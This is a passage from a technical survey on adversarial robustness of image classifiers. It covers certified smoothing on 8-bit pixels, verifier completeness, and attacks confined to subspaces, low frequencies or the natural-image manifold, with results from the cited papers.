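Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*, use the pixel range to avoid this. For each pixel value they draw a threshold s uniformly between 0 and 2λ, with λ at least 0.5 in the simplest version. If s is below 1, it splits the range in two, and the midpoint of the part containing the value replaces it. A value of 0.3 stays 0.3 if the threshold is 0.6, but becomes 0.6 if the threshold is 0.2. If s is 1 or more, the value becomes 0.5, so the classifier always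 receives the same value when s gives no information about the pixel.

A perturbation changes a processed value only if the threshold falls between the old and new pixel values, which has probability |δ_i|/(2λ). The probability that the processed image changes is at most the sum of these probabilities, ‖δ‖₁/(2λ). No class's vote share can change by more than that, so the certified radius is again λ(p_A − p_B).

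The sum is valid even if the thresholds depend on one another. Levine and Feizi therefore draw a single base threshold and give each pixel value a fixed offset from it, wrapping around at 2λ. The gain calculated above for independent noise does not carry over, because it came from multiplying separate probabilities. An 8-bit pixel value can take only 256 levels, so thresholds need only lie halfway between neighbouring levels, which leaves 2λ × 255 possible base thresholds. At λ = 6.06 that is about 3,091, few enough to try them all. With independent thresholds on a CIFAR-10 image, there would be 3,091^3072 combinations.

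Trying every threshold gives the exact vote. The method for uniform noise in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) instead draws 100,000 random samples per image, and its certificates hold with 99.9% probability. It estimates only the winner's share and assumes that a single rival could hold all the other votes, so a class with 45% of the votes gets no certificate. If exact counting shows that the runner-up has 25%, the same class gets a certified radius of 1.2 at λ = 6.06. Exact counting takes 0.41 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 13.44 seconds for random sampling.

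The table gives the certified accuracy that Levine and Feizi measured on CIFAR-10. Each figure is the best over 15 noise levels and two training methods.

| ℓ1 radius | Uniform noise, range and grid unused | Splitting, range and grid used |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.09% | 72.25% |
| 1 | 60.36% | 63.07% |
| 2 | 47.08% | 51.33% |
| 3 | 38.55% | 42.67% |
| 4 | 27.12% | 36.46% |

The classifiers in the two columns were trained differently, so the gap does not measure only the effect of a smaller allowed set. To separate the causes, Levine and Feizi also tested splitting with independent random thresholds. At medium noise, this version did about as well as uniform noise, so the advantage came from exact counting, which needs the grid. At high noise, most of the advantage came from the splitting itself, which needs only the range.

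The exact certificate covers images with whole-number pixel values. If an attacker could submit fractional values, thresholds halfway between levels would have the effect of rounding each value to the nearest level. A change of just over half a level would then count as a full level, so rounding could at most double the perturbation's ℓ1 size, and the certificate would still hold for at least half of its original radius.

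Recent figures are much higher. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 84.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 and 76.1% at 3. It attributes these results to a new way of estimating the votes rather than to the pixel range. The method passes the noise through a locally linear approximation of the network. The figures are hard to compare with Levine and Feizi's because their exact count needs no such approximation.

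Whole-number inputs also help to fix a flaw in ordinary smoothing. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voracek and Hein, 2023) showed that rounding errors can produce false certificates on CIFAR-10. Its corrected method runs at essentially the same speed as ordinary smoothing when the input is quantised, and its certificates were very similar to the unsound ones on the classifiers tested.

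### Complete verifiers and whole-number images

A verifier can be complete over real-valued images without being complete over 8-bit ones. Suppose a classifier errs only when a certain pixel lies between 100.3 and 100.7 grey levels. A verifier that is complete over real-valued images will find a counterexample, perhaps at 100.5, and correctly report that the classifier is not robust over the pixel box, even though it classifies every 8-bit image correctly. A proof of robustness over the box does carry over to 8-bit images, because the box contains them.

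Bu and colleagues, whose tests of attacks after rounding appear above, list five verifiers that lose their completeness in this way, including MIPVerify, Planet and ReluVal. They also ran several verifiers on MNIST and checked the counterexamples. MIPVerify's demonstration on 100 images found counterexamples for 42, none of which still fooled the classifier after rounding. Planet's success rate fell from 100% to 46%. The success rates did not fall for DLV, which searches discretised images, or SafeCV, which moves pixels only to their smallest or largest values.

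MIPVerify can search for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. Rounding undoes such perturbations most easily, which may be why all 42 failed. These failures leave the classifier's robustness on the 42 images undecided, because another whole-number image nearby may still fool it.

Rounding the radius down to a whole number of grey levels is an easy way to remove part of the mismatch. An ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 equals 25.5 grey levels, so a verifier that uses 25/255 instead covers a slightly smaller set that contains the same whole-number images. When Bu and colleagues reduced DeepPoly's radius from 0.3 to 76/255, its rate of counterexamples fell from 45% to 44%.

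A mixed-integer program could restore completeness by requiring every pixel value to be a whole number divided by 255, but for an MNIST digit that adds 784 integer variables, compared with about 121 undecided ReLUs in the network above. Solving the real-valued problem first takes less computation. If it has no counterexample, the proof also covers the grid, so the solver needs the integer variables only for the remaining images.

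## Confining an attacker to a subspace

Limits on pixel values apply to each value separately, and in most photographs they still allow perturbations in nearly every direction. Other validity conditions rule out whole directions. For example, a perturbation that has to be smooth can't alternate between neighbouring pixels. The simplest such condition confines the perturbation to a linear subspace, a set that contains every sum and multiple of its members. If the subspace has k dimensions, the attacker can use only k of the original d independent directions.

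### The cost for a linear classifier

A linear classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of f(x) = w·x + b, where w lists the weights. A perturbation δ changes f by w·δ. For a given length, this change is largest when δ is parallel to w, so the shortest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary has length |f(x)|/‖w‖.

When δ is confined to a subspace, only the part of w that lies in the subspace affects w·δ. Let P be the projection onto the subspace. For every allowed δ, w·δ equals Pw·δ, so the best direction is parallel to Pw and the shortest perturbation has length |f(x)|/‖Pw‖. Confinement therefore lengthens the shortest perturbation by a factor of ‖w‖/‖Pw‖. With w = (3, 4) and an attacker who may change only the first value, the factor is 5/3. The factor is 1 if w lies in the subspace, and no attack works if w is perpendicular to it.

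A random k-dimensional subspace contains on average a share k/d of the squared length of the weight vector w, so an attacker confined to it needs a perturbation about √(d/k) times as large. For a CIFAR-10 image with d = 3,072 and k = 30, this factor is roughly ten and varies by only about 13% from one random subspace to another. The increase can be much larger under the ℓ∞ distance. If all weights have the same size and the attacker can change only 30 of the 3,072 pixel values, the necessary radius grows by a factor of d/k, which is about 102.

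Suppose a perturbation of length 0.1 fools a classifier. In a typical random subspace of 30 dimensions, the attacker needs a length of about 1, so the classifier looks robust on this image at the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5, even though it hasn't changed and the 30 directions have nothing to do with images. If robustness rises when an attacker has to stay within a low-dimensional set of natural-looking images, researchers need to compare the rise with √(d/k), where d is the dimension of the input space and k that of the subspace, before crediting it to the images' naturalness.

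Forcing an attacker to use perturbations ten times longer often gives little protection, because the perturbations that fool ordinary networks are so short to begin with. *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2023) cites an attack called SimBA that changed as few as 1,665 randomly chosen coordinates out of about 150,000 in ImageNet images and still succeeded more than 98.6% of the time. By the linear rule, that restriction should make the necessary perturbation about 9.5 times longer.

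### Curved decision boundaries

Dohmatob and colleagues define a subspace's fooling rate as the share of images that an attacker can push across the boundary with a perturbation of length ε inside that subspace. In their analysis, the rate depends on the image's margin and the alignment α. The margin is f(x) divided by the length of its gradient, which is the distance to the boundary if f is linear. The alignment is the fraction of the gradient's length that remains after projection onto the subspace.

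For a random subspace, they prove that the alignment is at least √(k/d) − t with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−t²d/2). With k = 30 and d = 3,072, there is at least a 95% chance that the alignment is more than half of √(k/d), in which case the attacker needs a perturbation less than about 20 times as long as an unrestricted attacker would. In their example, the data are normally distributed and the boundary is linear and passes through the centre. For d = 3,072, a typical data point has length 55, and an attacker limited to 55 random directions can move about 68% of the points on one side across the boundary with perturbations of length 7.4.

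On a curved boundary the gradient changes along the way. If it changes by at most L per unit of distance, moving a distance s along the projected gradient lowers f by at least

s‖P∇f(x)‖ − Ls²/2.

The first term is the linear gain, and the second is the most that curvature can subtract from it. If s is at most αβ/L, where β is a lower bound on the gradient's length, curvature removes no more than half of the gain. An attacker with budget ε in this range therefore succeeds on every image whose margin is at most αε/2, except images with weak or badly aligned gradients.

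A larger budget doesn't always help an attacker who can move only along certain directions. If the wrong class occupies a ball, the attacker may miss it however far the attack goes. For convex f, Dohmatob and colleagues also prove that an attack of length ε can't succeed on an image whose margin exceeds ε times the largest alignment available in the subspace.

The proofs cover wide ReLU networks with random weights, including those in which only the last layer has been trained, and two-layer networks in the "lazy regime", where training barely moves the weights. For fully trained networks the evidence is only experimental, and comes from a small MNIST network, a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and an adversarially trained MNIST network. The measured fooling rates stayed above the predicted minimum in every case, and adversarial training lowered them only slightly.

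An attack confined to a well-chosen subspace can succeed with a much smaller perturbation than one confined to a random subspace. Suppose ten directions contain, on average over images, 90% of the squared length of the normalised gradient. By Dohmatob and colleagues' theorem, the alignment with those ten directions is at least one half on at least 87% of images. For these images, under a linear approximation, the confined attack needs a perturbation at most twice as long as an unrestricted attack does, compared with about 17.5 times as long for ten random directions. In their experiments, a single direction dominated the gradients, and moving images along it fooled the networks on many of them.

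### When valid images fill a known subspace

The subspace may also be the one that contains all the training images. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, analyse what a network learns about the directions perpendicular to this subspace. They train one layer of ReLU neurons and keep the output layer fixed. Each training step adds a linear combination of training images to a neuron's weights. Those images have no perpendicular part, so the perpendicular part of the weights keeps its random starting value throughout training.

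With standard starting values, this leaves a large gradient. If ℓ directions are perpendicular to the data and a share a of the neurons is active on an image, the perpendicular gradient has length at least

√(aℓ/(2d))

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). For data in 30 of 3,072 dimensions and half the neurons active, that is about 0.5. If the network's score for such an image is 2, a perpendicular change of length 4 would cancel it under the linear approximation, while an image whose values are all close to 1 has length 55.

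Since neurons switch on and off as the image changes, a large gradient doesn't guarantee a wrong label. Melamed and colleagues therefore prove separately that moving any image in the subspace along the same perpendicular direction can flip its label, although the distance needed depends on the image. The proof requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)ln(m²d), which allows no more than eight neurons in the example above. Melamed and colleagues regard this requirement as a limitation of their technique, which seems plausible, but we can conclude little from the theorem about networks of practical width.

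The perpendicular gradient can be shrunk during training by using smaller starting weights or ℓ2 regularisation, which penalises large weights. Smaller starting weights reduce the gradient in proportion. ℓ2 regularisation multiplies the perpendicular weights by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the step size and λ the strength of the penalty, and fitting the data never increases them again. This can be slow. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, plain gradient descent takes about 87,000 steps to shrink these weights 78-fold, the reduction required by Melamed and colleagues' result at d = 3,072.

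They tested smaller starting weights on three-layer networks with two datasets: points on a 28-dimensional sphere inside a 784-dimensional space, and MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. For 200 random points, they measured how large a perturbation projected gradient descent needed to fool the network. Smaller starting weights increased this size for unrestricted attacks and for attacks perpendicular to the data subspace, but hardly changed it for attacks within the subspace. The networks were therefore more robust by the usual measure, but would have been little harder to fool for an attacker who has to submit valid images.

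Real photographs fit this setting only roughly. In CIFAR-10, 98 directions account for 90% of the variance and 216 for 95%. The images still vary slightly in the remaining directions, so training adjusts the weights there a little.

### Inserted pixels that never change

In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately created unused directions. They spread the pixels of each CIFAR-10 image over a larger grid and filled the gaps with a constant. In the main experiment, only one pixel in 25 came from the original image. A ResNet-18 trained on the expanded images was more accurate than one trained on the originals. They let ℓ∞ attacks with a radius of 8/255 change every pixel, then reset the inserted pixels to the constant. The table gives accuracy in each case.

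| Attack | Original images | Expanded images | Expanded, then reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.47% | 95.63% | 95.63% |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.07% | 0.00% | 88.11% |
| AutoAttack | 0.01% | 0.00% | 86.25% |
| BIM | 0.11% | 0.00% | 60.02% |

Most of the attacks' effect had evidently come from changes to the inserted pixels. Bai and colleagues conclude that the loss rises steeply as those pixels change and that the network is stable to changes in the original ones.

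The second half of that conclusion doesn't follow. The attacks didn't account for the reset, so they weren't optimised to succeed through the image pixels alone. An attacker who expected the reset would change only the image pixels. That still leaves 3,072 values to change within a radius of 8/255, which was enough to reduce the ordinary network's accuracy to 0.01%. Bai and colleagues report no such attack and say that they aren't proposing an undefeatable defence. In their table, robust accuracy after the reset is at most 60.02%, because the network misclassified the rest of BIM's images.

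Other experiments by Bai and colleagues give some evidence of what such an attacker could do. The network's first layer slides a 7 × 7 window of weights across the image in fixed steps, and they varied both the step and the spacing of the original pixels. Accuracy under AutoAttack after the reset was 0.01% or less in the four settings where the step was a multiple of the spacing, and above 20% in every other setting. Those four settings were steps of 2, 3 and 4 with an equal spacing, and a step of 4 with a spacing of 2.

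Bai and colleagues attribute weak recovery to uneven sampling of the inserted pixels. The four complete failures may have a more specific explanation, based on Melamed and colleagues' argument. In these settings, each weight in the window always lands on image pixels or always lands on inserted ones. If the inserted pixels are 0, the weights that land on them get no signal from the data, and the ℓ2 regularisation used in training shrinks those weights to almost zero. The attack then gains nothing from changing the inserted pixels and has to change the original ones, which succeeds on practically every image. If this is right, the original pixels were also vulnerable in the other settings, but the attacks there had easier targets in the inserted pixels.

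### Certificates for attackers who stay in the subspace

A known subspace can also help prove that a defence is robust. In *Certified Defenses Against Near-Subspace Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks*, Pal and Vidal assume that each class has its own low-dimensional subspace and that the attacker must stay in the subspace of the image's true class. They don't limit the perturbation's size, because they assume that any image in that subspace still belongs to the class.

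Pal and Vidal's classifier writes an image as a weighted sum of training images, keeping the sum of the absolute weights as small as possible. This tends to select only a few training images, and their labels decide the prediction, for instance by majority. Pal and Vidal prove that the classifier selects the same images for every positive combination of those images. If it selects s₁ and s₂ for the image 2s₁ + 3s₂, it also selects them for 0.1s₁ + 50s₂, so the prediction is the same. The certified region is an unbounded cone, whereas the certificates in the previous section cover a ball of fixed radius.

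A second version allows images to lie within a small ℓ2 distance of their subspace, and the certified region becomes a polyhedron. Pal and Vidal illustrate it with a few MNIST digits but give no certified accuracy for a whole test set. The guarantee's usefulness depends on whether real classes lie close to separate flat subspaces, which is far more doubtful for photographs than for digits.

### Low-frequency perturbations

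JPEG applies the discrete cosine transform to blocks of 8 × 8 values, but the transform can also describe a whole image as a sum of wave patterns from smooth to fine. An attacker who uses only the smoothest patterns works in a low-frequency subspace. In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) restricted Carlini and Wagner's attack to such a subspace on ImageNet. The lengths in the table are calculated from the mean squared errors they report, and the last column gives √(d/k), the prediction for a random subspace of the same size.

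| Dimensions available | Success | Length relative to unrestricted attack | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,528 (all) | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 2,352 | 100% | 1.6 | 8 |
| 588 | 95.5% | 2.4 | 16 |
| 147 | 56.0% | 2.4 | 32 |

The last two lengths probably understate how much the restriction lengthens perturbations, because the attack failed on some images, presumably the hardest. The second row avoids this problem because the attack lost no successes with 1/64 of the dimensions, and it needed perturbations only 1.6 times as long. Under the linear model, the smoothest 1.6% of patterns therefore contain about 40% of the gradient's squared length.

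This concentration helps an attacker who can't compute gradients and has to try random directions. The average alignment between the gradient w and a random direction in a k-dimensional subspace is proportional to ‖Pw‖/√k. Restricting the guesses to a random subspace leaves the alignment unchanged, since ‖Pw‖ shrinks as fast as √k. Restricting them to the 2,352 smoothest patterns increases it about fivefold. Guo and colleagues report that this restriction cut the number of classifier queries by a factor of four for the boundary attack and by a factor of two for another attack of this kind. The boundary attack also fooled Google's Cloud Vision service with about 1,000 queries.

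In these experiments the restriction let the search use fewer queries, but an attacker with enough queries would do at least as well without it. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, found that the restricted attack succeeded more often than the unrestricted one in some cases. They attacked an undefended ImageNet network, an adversarially trained one, and the four best defences from the NIPS 2017 competition. They rebuilt each of these defences as a preprocessing step in front of the adversarially trained network. For comparison, they also restricted the attack to high frequencies, middle frequencies and random sets of frequencies, with the same number of dimensions each time.

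When the attacker had full access to the adversarially trained network, low-frequency attacks succeeded more often than unrestricted ones after a single step, and also after ten steps if the attack had to produce a particular wrong class. With ten steps and any wrong class allowed, the unrestricted attack succeeded consistently, so low-frequency attacks had no advantage. On the undefended network, restricting the attack to low frequencies only reduced its success. Attacks restricted to high, middle or random frequencies did worse than low-frequency attacks throughout, so having fewer dimensions to search can't explain the gains.

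The advantage was larger when Sharma and colleagues computed a perturbation on one network and used it against another. Low-frequency perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network worked just as well when the competition's winning preprocessing step, a trained denoiser, was placed in front of that network. In untargeted attacks, where any wrong class counts as success, low-frequency perturbations also transferred better from other networks to the defended ones. The restriction did not improve transfer between undefended networks.

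These results are consistent with the rule that a smaller allowed set can't lower true robust accuracy. The one-step attacks stopped before they had fully searched the larger set. In the transfer attacks, more steps may not help, because the search raises the loss of one network while the test uses another. Without the restriction, an attack can use much of its budget on fine patterns that fool only the first network or that a denoiser removes.

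Sharma and colleagues suggest that adversarial training on ImageNet removed weaknesses mainly at higher frequencies. This is consistent with a later measurement in *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022), where perturbations computed on an adversarially trained ImageNet network had a larger share of their energy at low frequencies than those computed on an ordinary one.

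CIFAR-10 images are too small to show the effect. Sharma and colleagues used an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 to attack Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which misclassifies 12.9% of unperturbed images. The table gives the share of images the network misclassified under attack.

| Frequencies kept per colour | Full access to the network | Transfer from another adversarially trained network |
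|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 (all) | 54.6% | 38.1% |
| 16 × 16 | 46.4% | 28.8% |
| 8 × 8 | 37.0% | 25.4% |
| 4 × 4 | 26.5% | 20.0% |

For an attacker with full access, measured robust accuracy rises from 45.4% to 73.5% as the attack is restricted to fewer frequencies, although the network is the same in every row.

Smooth perturbations can still be visible. Sharma and colleagues found that, at the competition's radius of 16/255, low-frequency changes were easier to see than unrestricted ones, though people could still tell what the images showed.

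### Low-rank perturbations

The number of classes limits how many directions an attacker needs at any one point. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) considers a network with C class scores. Each score has a gradient with respect to the image, and the gradient of any loss computed from the scores is a weighted sum of those C gradients. If the network is linear near the image, the shortest successful perturbation is parallel to the difference between two of these gradients, so it lies in a subspace of at most C dimensions. That is at most 10 of the 3,072 image dimensions for CIFAR-10, and 1,000 of 150,528 for ImageNet.

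Under the linear model, confining an attacker to this subspace doesn't weaken the attack, because the subspace contains w. But the subspace is specific to one image, and finding it requires the same gradients that an unrestricted attacker would use. It also rotates as the image changes, so an attack with many steps may leave the subspace it started in. A subspace that works for many images requires their gradients to share directions, which doesn't follow from this argument.

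Liu and colleagues considered a different kind of rank, treating each colour channel of 1,000 images as a matrix. They recorded how much an attack changed each matrix's singular values, which measure the strength of its independent row-and-column patterns. About 70% of the relative changes were close to zero on ImageNet and about 80% on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. They took this as evidence that the perturbations have low rank. However, a perturbation of any rank will leave the larger singular values almost unchanged if it is small compared with the image.

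Liu and colleagues' attack tests the idea more directly. It computes gradients on a reference network with separate data, trains an autoencoder to compress them, and restricts a query-based attack's random directions to those the autoencoder can produce. They report consistent improvements over the unrestricted attacks, even when the reference network and data differ substantially from the target's. This suggests that different networks' gradients have some directions in common.

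### How many dimensions a class occupies

An attacker's cost also depends on the shape of the region to be reached. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all images in the pixel box to which a network assigns a given class with more than 90% probability. To sample it, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was confident enough. They then calculated the samples' participation ratio,

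(Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i²,

where λ_i is the variance along the i-th principal direction. The ratio equals d if the samples vary equally in all d directions and 1 if they vary in only one.

The ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, about 250 for the most robust networks and about 10 for real photographs of one class. Across 18 networks, higher robust accuracy was associated with a lower ratio, and robust ImageNet networks followed the same trend. A second estimate, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the ordinary network, about 150 for the most robust ones and 20 to 24 for photographs.

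Salvatore and colleagues argue that adversarial examples arise because a region that extends in almost every direction passes close to every image. They support this with a simple model in which the region is a filled n-dimensional ellipsoid at a random place in the pixel box. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is (d − n)/6, plus a term for the ellipsoid's limited size. As n rises to 3,072, the total falls from about 500 to about 50. In the real networks, the distance from noise to the region also shrank as the ratio grew.

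The correlation is partly built into the method, though. A network that is easy to fool becomes confident after a tiny change to the starting noise, so its samples remain almost pure noise, which varies in every direction. On a robust network, the search has to move each sample much further, towards patterns that the samples share, which lowers the ratio. The ratio is also not strictly a dimension, because the region has all 3,072 dimensions for every network. A network's probabilities change continuously, so any image it classifies with more than 90% confidence has a small neighbourhood of images that also qualify.

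Nearly all of the samples looked like noise to people, even for a network with 43% robust accuracy. Recognisable horses, dogs and deer appeared only for the more robust networks, in the classes with the lowest ratios. For the network with 71% robust accuracy, they appeared at ratios of 80 to 140.

The estimates for real photographs also suggest roughly how much an attacker is limited by having to submit natural-looking images. If photographs of one class vary locally in about 20 directions, confining the attacker to 20 random directions would already make the shortest adversarial perturbation about 12 times as long.

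## Attacks confined to natural-looking images

The set of natural images is curved, unlike a linear subspace. If a camera circles a parked car, its photographs trace a curved path through pixel space, and averaging two of them produces a double exposure instead of another view of the car. Researchers call the set of natural images the natural-image manifold and usually assume that it is thin, so that only a few of the many directions leading away from a photograph lead to other photographs. An attacker who has to submit natural-looking images must stay on or near this manifold.

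### Tangent and normal directions

Suppose the images near x depend smoothly on k numbers z, such as the camera angle and the brightness, so that x = D(z) for some function D. A small change Δz changes the image by about JΔz, where J is the d × k matrix of D's derivatives. The vectors JΔz form the tangent space at x, a k-dimensional linear subspace. Directions perpendicular to it are called normal. Any perturbation δ splits into a tangential part Pδ and a normal part δ − Pδ, where P = J(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ is the projection onto the tangent space.

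A circle of radius 1 around the origin is a simple manifold. At x = (1, 0) the tangent direction is vertical, so the perturbation (0.3, 0.4) has the tangential part (0, 0.4) and the normal part (0.3, 0). Adding only the tangential part gives (1, 0.4), which is 0.077 outside the circle. On any curved manifold, a tangential step leaves the manifold by a distance that grows roughly with the square of the step's length, so an attack must also move the point back onto the manifold. For the circle, dividing the point by its length does this.

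### Estimating the manifold

For real photographs, the function D is unknown and has to be learned from examples. The usual tool is an autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses an image to k numbers (its code) and a decoder network rebuilds the image from them. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, change one number in the code slightly, decode the original and changed codes, and take the difference between the two images as one tangent direction. Repeating this for each number gives all k directions. Yi, Lai and Li (2026), in *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training*, decode several nearby codes for each number and use the direction in which the decoded images vary most.

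In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), Stutz, Hein and Schiele train a separate generative network for each class. Each is an autoencoder paired with a second network trained to distinguish decoded images from real ones, which pushes the decoder towards realistic output. In some experiments they use a cruder estimate of the surface on which natural images lie, the flat space through an image and its 50 nearest neighbours. An attacker can also sample from a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. Such a model represents which images are likely but does not supply an explicit surface.

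Any of these estimates of the manifold can omit real images or include unreal ones. Omissions make the classifier look more robust than it is, because a confined attack can't reach the missing images. Including unreal images can make it look less robust than it is, because the attack may succeed with pictures that no camera would produce.

The errors can be large compared with the perturbations under study. Shamir and colleagues report that the average ℓ2 distance between an image and its reconstruction was 2.1 on MNIST, 7.88 on CIFAR-10 and 38.8 on ImageNet. The perturbations that fooled their classifiers had average lengths of only about 1.0, 0.30 and 0.15. On ImageNet, then, they calculated the tangent space at a point about 260 times as far from the photograph as the adversarial example was. (The mean squared errors they also report imply shorter distances, though on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet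 these are still longer than the perturbations.)

### A confined attack step by step

Mahler, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent*, estimate the manifold with a kernel method instead of a neural network. The kernel k(x, y) gives every pair of images a similarity that falls with their distance, measured relative to the distances to their nearest neighbours, so that crowded and sparse regions get similar treatment. The leading eigenvectors of the table of similarities between training images then behave like functions that vary slowly along the manifold. An eigenvector φ with eigenvalue λ has one value for each training image x_j, and the Nyström extension gives it a value at any new point x:

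φ(x) = (1/λ) Σ_j k(x, x_j) φ(x_j).

Mahler and colleagues apply the same extension to the pixel values. Each pixel value is a function on the training images, and extending all of these functions to a new point x produces a complete image. In their tests, the result was close to the nearest point on the manifold, so the extension works as a projection. Using only the leading eigenvectors also smooths out noise. With 20 eigenvectors, the extension mapped points from a noisy circle onto a clean circle.

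The attack repeats five operations:

1. It calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the image.
2. It finds the tangent directions at the image's position on the manifold, using smooth vector fields fitted to the whole dataset.
3. It projects the gradient onto the tangent space and takes a step in that direction.
4. It returns the result to the manifold with the Nyström projection.
5. It classifies the new image and, if the label is still correct, starts again from there.

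The attack has no radius ε and can move any distance along the manifold, because the manifold contains images of only one class and so is supposed to keep the label correct.

Mahler and colleagues tested this on computer-generated pictures of seven types of vehicle, viewed at one-degree intervals all the way around and from 1° to 45° above. The views vary only in these two angles, so they used two tangent directions. They trained a classifier on views from 10° to 30° above and started the attack from a pickup truck seen from 30° above, at 100° around. After a few steps, the attack reached a view that the classifier got wrong, at 39.36° above and 101.22° around. This perturbation amounts to moving the camera up by about nine degrees, whereas an ordinary one looks like noise.

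This may not count as an adversarial example, because the classifier had not been trained on trucks viewed from above 30°, and a direct check of views in that region also found errors. A second experiment provides stronger evidence, because the manifold covered only angles used in training and the network had undergone adversarial training. The attack made the network classify a luxury SUV as a "box truck" using images with a reflection on the vehicle's side. Mahler and colleagues then found that the same reflection occurs rarely in the training data and commonly causes that mistake.

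Mahler and colleagues found that the projected gradient was several orders of magnitude shorter than the full one, and in their first experiment they had to multiply it by about 2.4 million to get a useful step. Projecting onto any plane would cause some of this shrinkage. The images have 128 × 128 × 3 = 49,152 values, so projecting a random direction onto two dimensions shortens it about 157-fold. The method is harder to apply to real photographs because a class of them rarely varies along a few known, continuous parameters, and Mahler and colleagues say it needs more work before it can handle them.

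### Is the set of natural images thin?

An attacker confined to the manifold of natural images should find almost no adversarial examples if three claims hold: the manifold is thin, ordinary attacks succeed by leaving it, and classifiers are accurate on it.

The estimates by Salvatore and colleagues in the previous section support the claim that natural images form a thin set, since photographs of one class vary in roughly 10 to 24 directions out of 3,072. But whether a set is thin depends on the scale. The ImageNet perturbations of length 0.15 change a typical value by about a tenth of a grey level. Rounding a scene's pixel values to whole numbers moves it by about 0.44, three times as far, and in no particular direction. At that scale, real photographs spread out in every direction, and an adversarial image is no farther from an ideal surface than an ordinary image file is. Unlike rounding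 error, however, the adversarial image's small deviation points in a direction to which the classifier is sensitive.

### Do ordinary attacks leave it?

Stutz and colleagues measured how far adversarial images lie from a manifold they knew exactly. Their FONTS dataset contains the letters A to J from 1,000 typefaces, shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated at random. For each adversarial image, they searched for the nearest image that could be made from the same letter and typeface, and nearly always recovered the original. The distance to the manifold was therefore about equal to the length of the perturbation, so they concluded that the perturbation leaves the manifold almost at right angles. They found a similar result for handwritten characters from EMNIST, an extension of MNIST, using a nearest-neighbour estimate of the manifold.

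They also suggest why the gradient would be normal to the manifold. If training has made the loss constant along the manifold near an image, the derivative of the loss in every tangent direction is zero. But this explanation assumes that the classifier does equally well on all nearby natural images, which is what a confined attack is supposed to test.

The measurement is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any direction is nearly perpendicular to a low-dimensional set. The FONTS transformations have six parameters and each image has 784 values, so the perpendicular part of a random perturbation would be about 99.6% as long as the whole perturbation. Random perturbations would give distances much like those measured.

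Shamir and colleagues compare their results with random directions. They split successful ℓ2 perturbations into tangential and normal parts, and separately ran attacks restricted to the tangent space. The table is calculated from their averages. "Effect" means the change in the gap between the wrong class's score and the correct class's score.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of the estimated manifold | 16 of 784 | 128 of 3,072 | 3,584 of 150,528 |
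| Tangential share of squared length, random direction | 2.0% | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| Tangential share of squared length, adversarial perturbation | 7.4% | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| Share of the effect due to the tangential part | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Length of a tangential attack, relative to an unrestricted one | 3.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| The same for a random subspace, √(d/k) | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |

Shamir and colleagues emphasise that the tangential part of the perturbations has little effect, and conclude that networks rely mainly on off-manifold directions. The percentages are small, but the manifold also makes up a small share of the dimensions. The perturbations were clearly more tangential than chance would predict on MNIST, slightly more on ImageNet, and slightly less on CIFAR-10.

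The lower rows add little independent evidence, because all these figures describe one quantity, the part of the gradient that lies in the estimated tangent space. For a linear classifier, the tangential part's share of the effect equals its share of the squared length. The rule for subspaces in the previous section predicts relative lengths of 3.7, 5.6 and 5.5 for tangential attacks, close to what Shamir and colleagues measured. The tangent-space estimate also covers only two classes each for CIFAR-10 (planes and cars) and ImageNet (goldfish and white sharks).

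Yi and colleagues found that perturbations against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network made a mean angle of 74° with the tangent space of the estimated manifold, with a range of 57° to 81°. A random perturbation would make an angle of about 78°, given the 128-dimensional code they use for CIFAR-10. So ordinary attacks mostly leave the estimated manifold, but no more than random noise would.

Restricting attacks to the manifold can still raise measured robustness a great deal. On CIFAR-10, tangential attacks had an average length of 1.87, compared with 0.30 for unrestricted attacks. At the usual radius of 0.5, a tangential attack would presumably fail on most images where an unrestricted attack succeeds.

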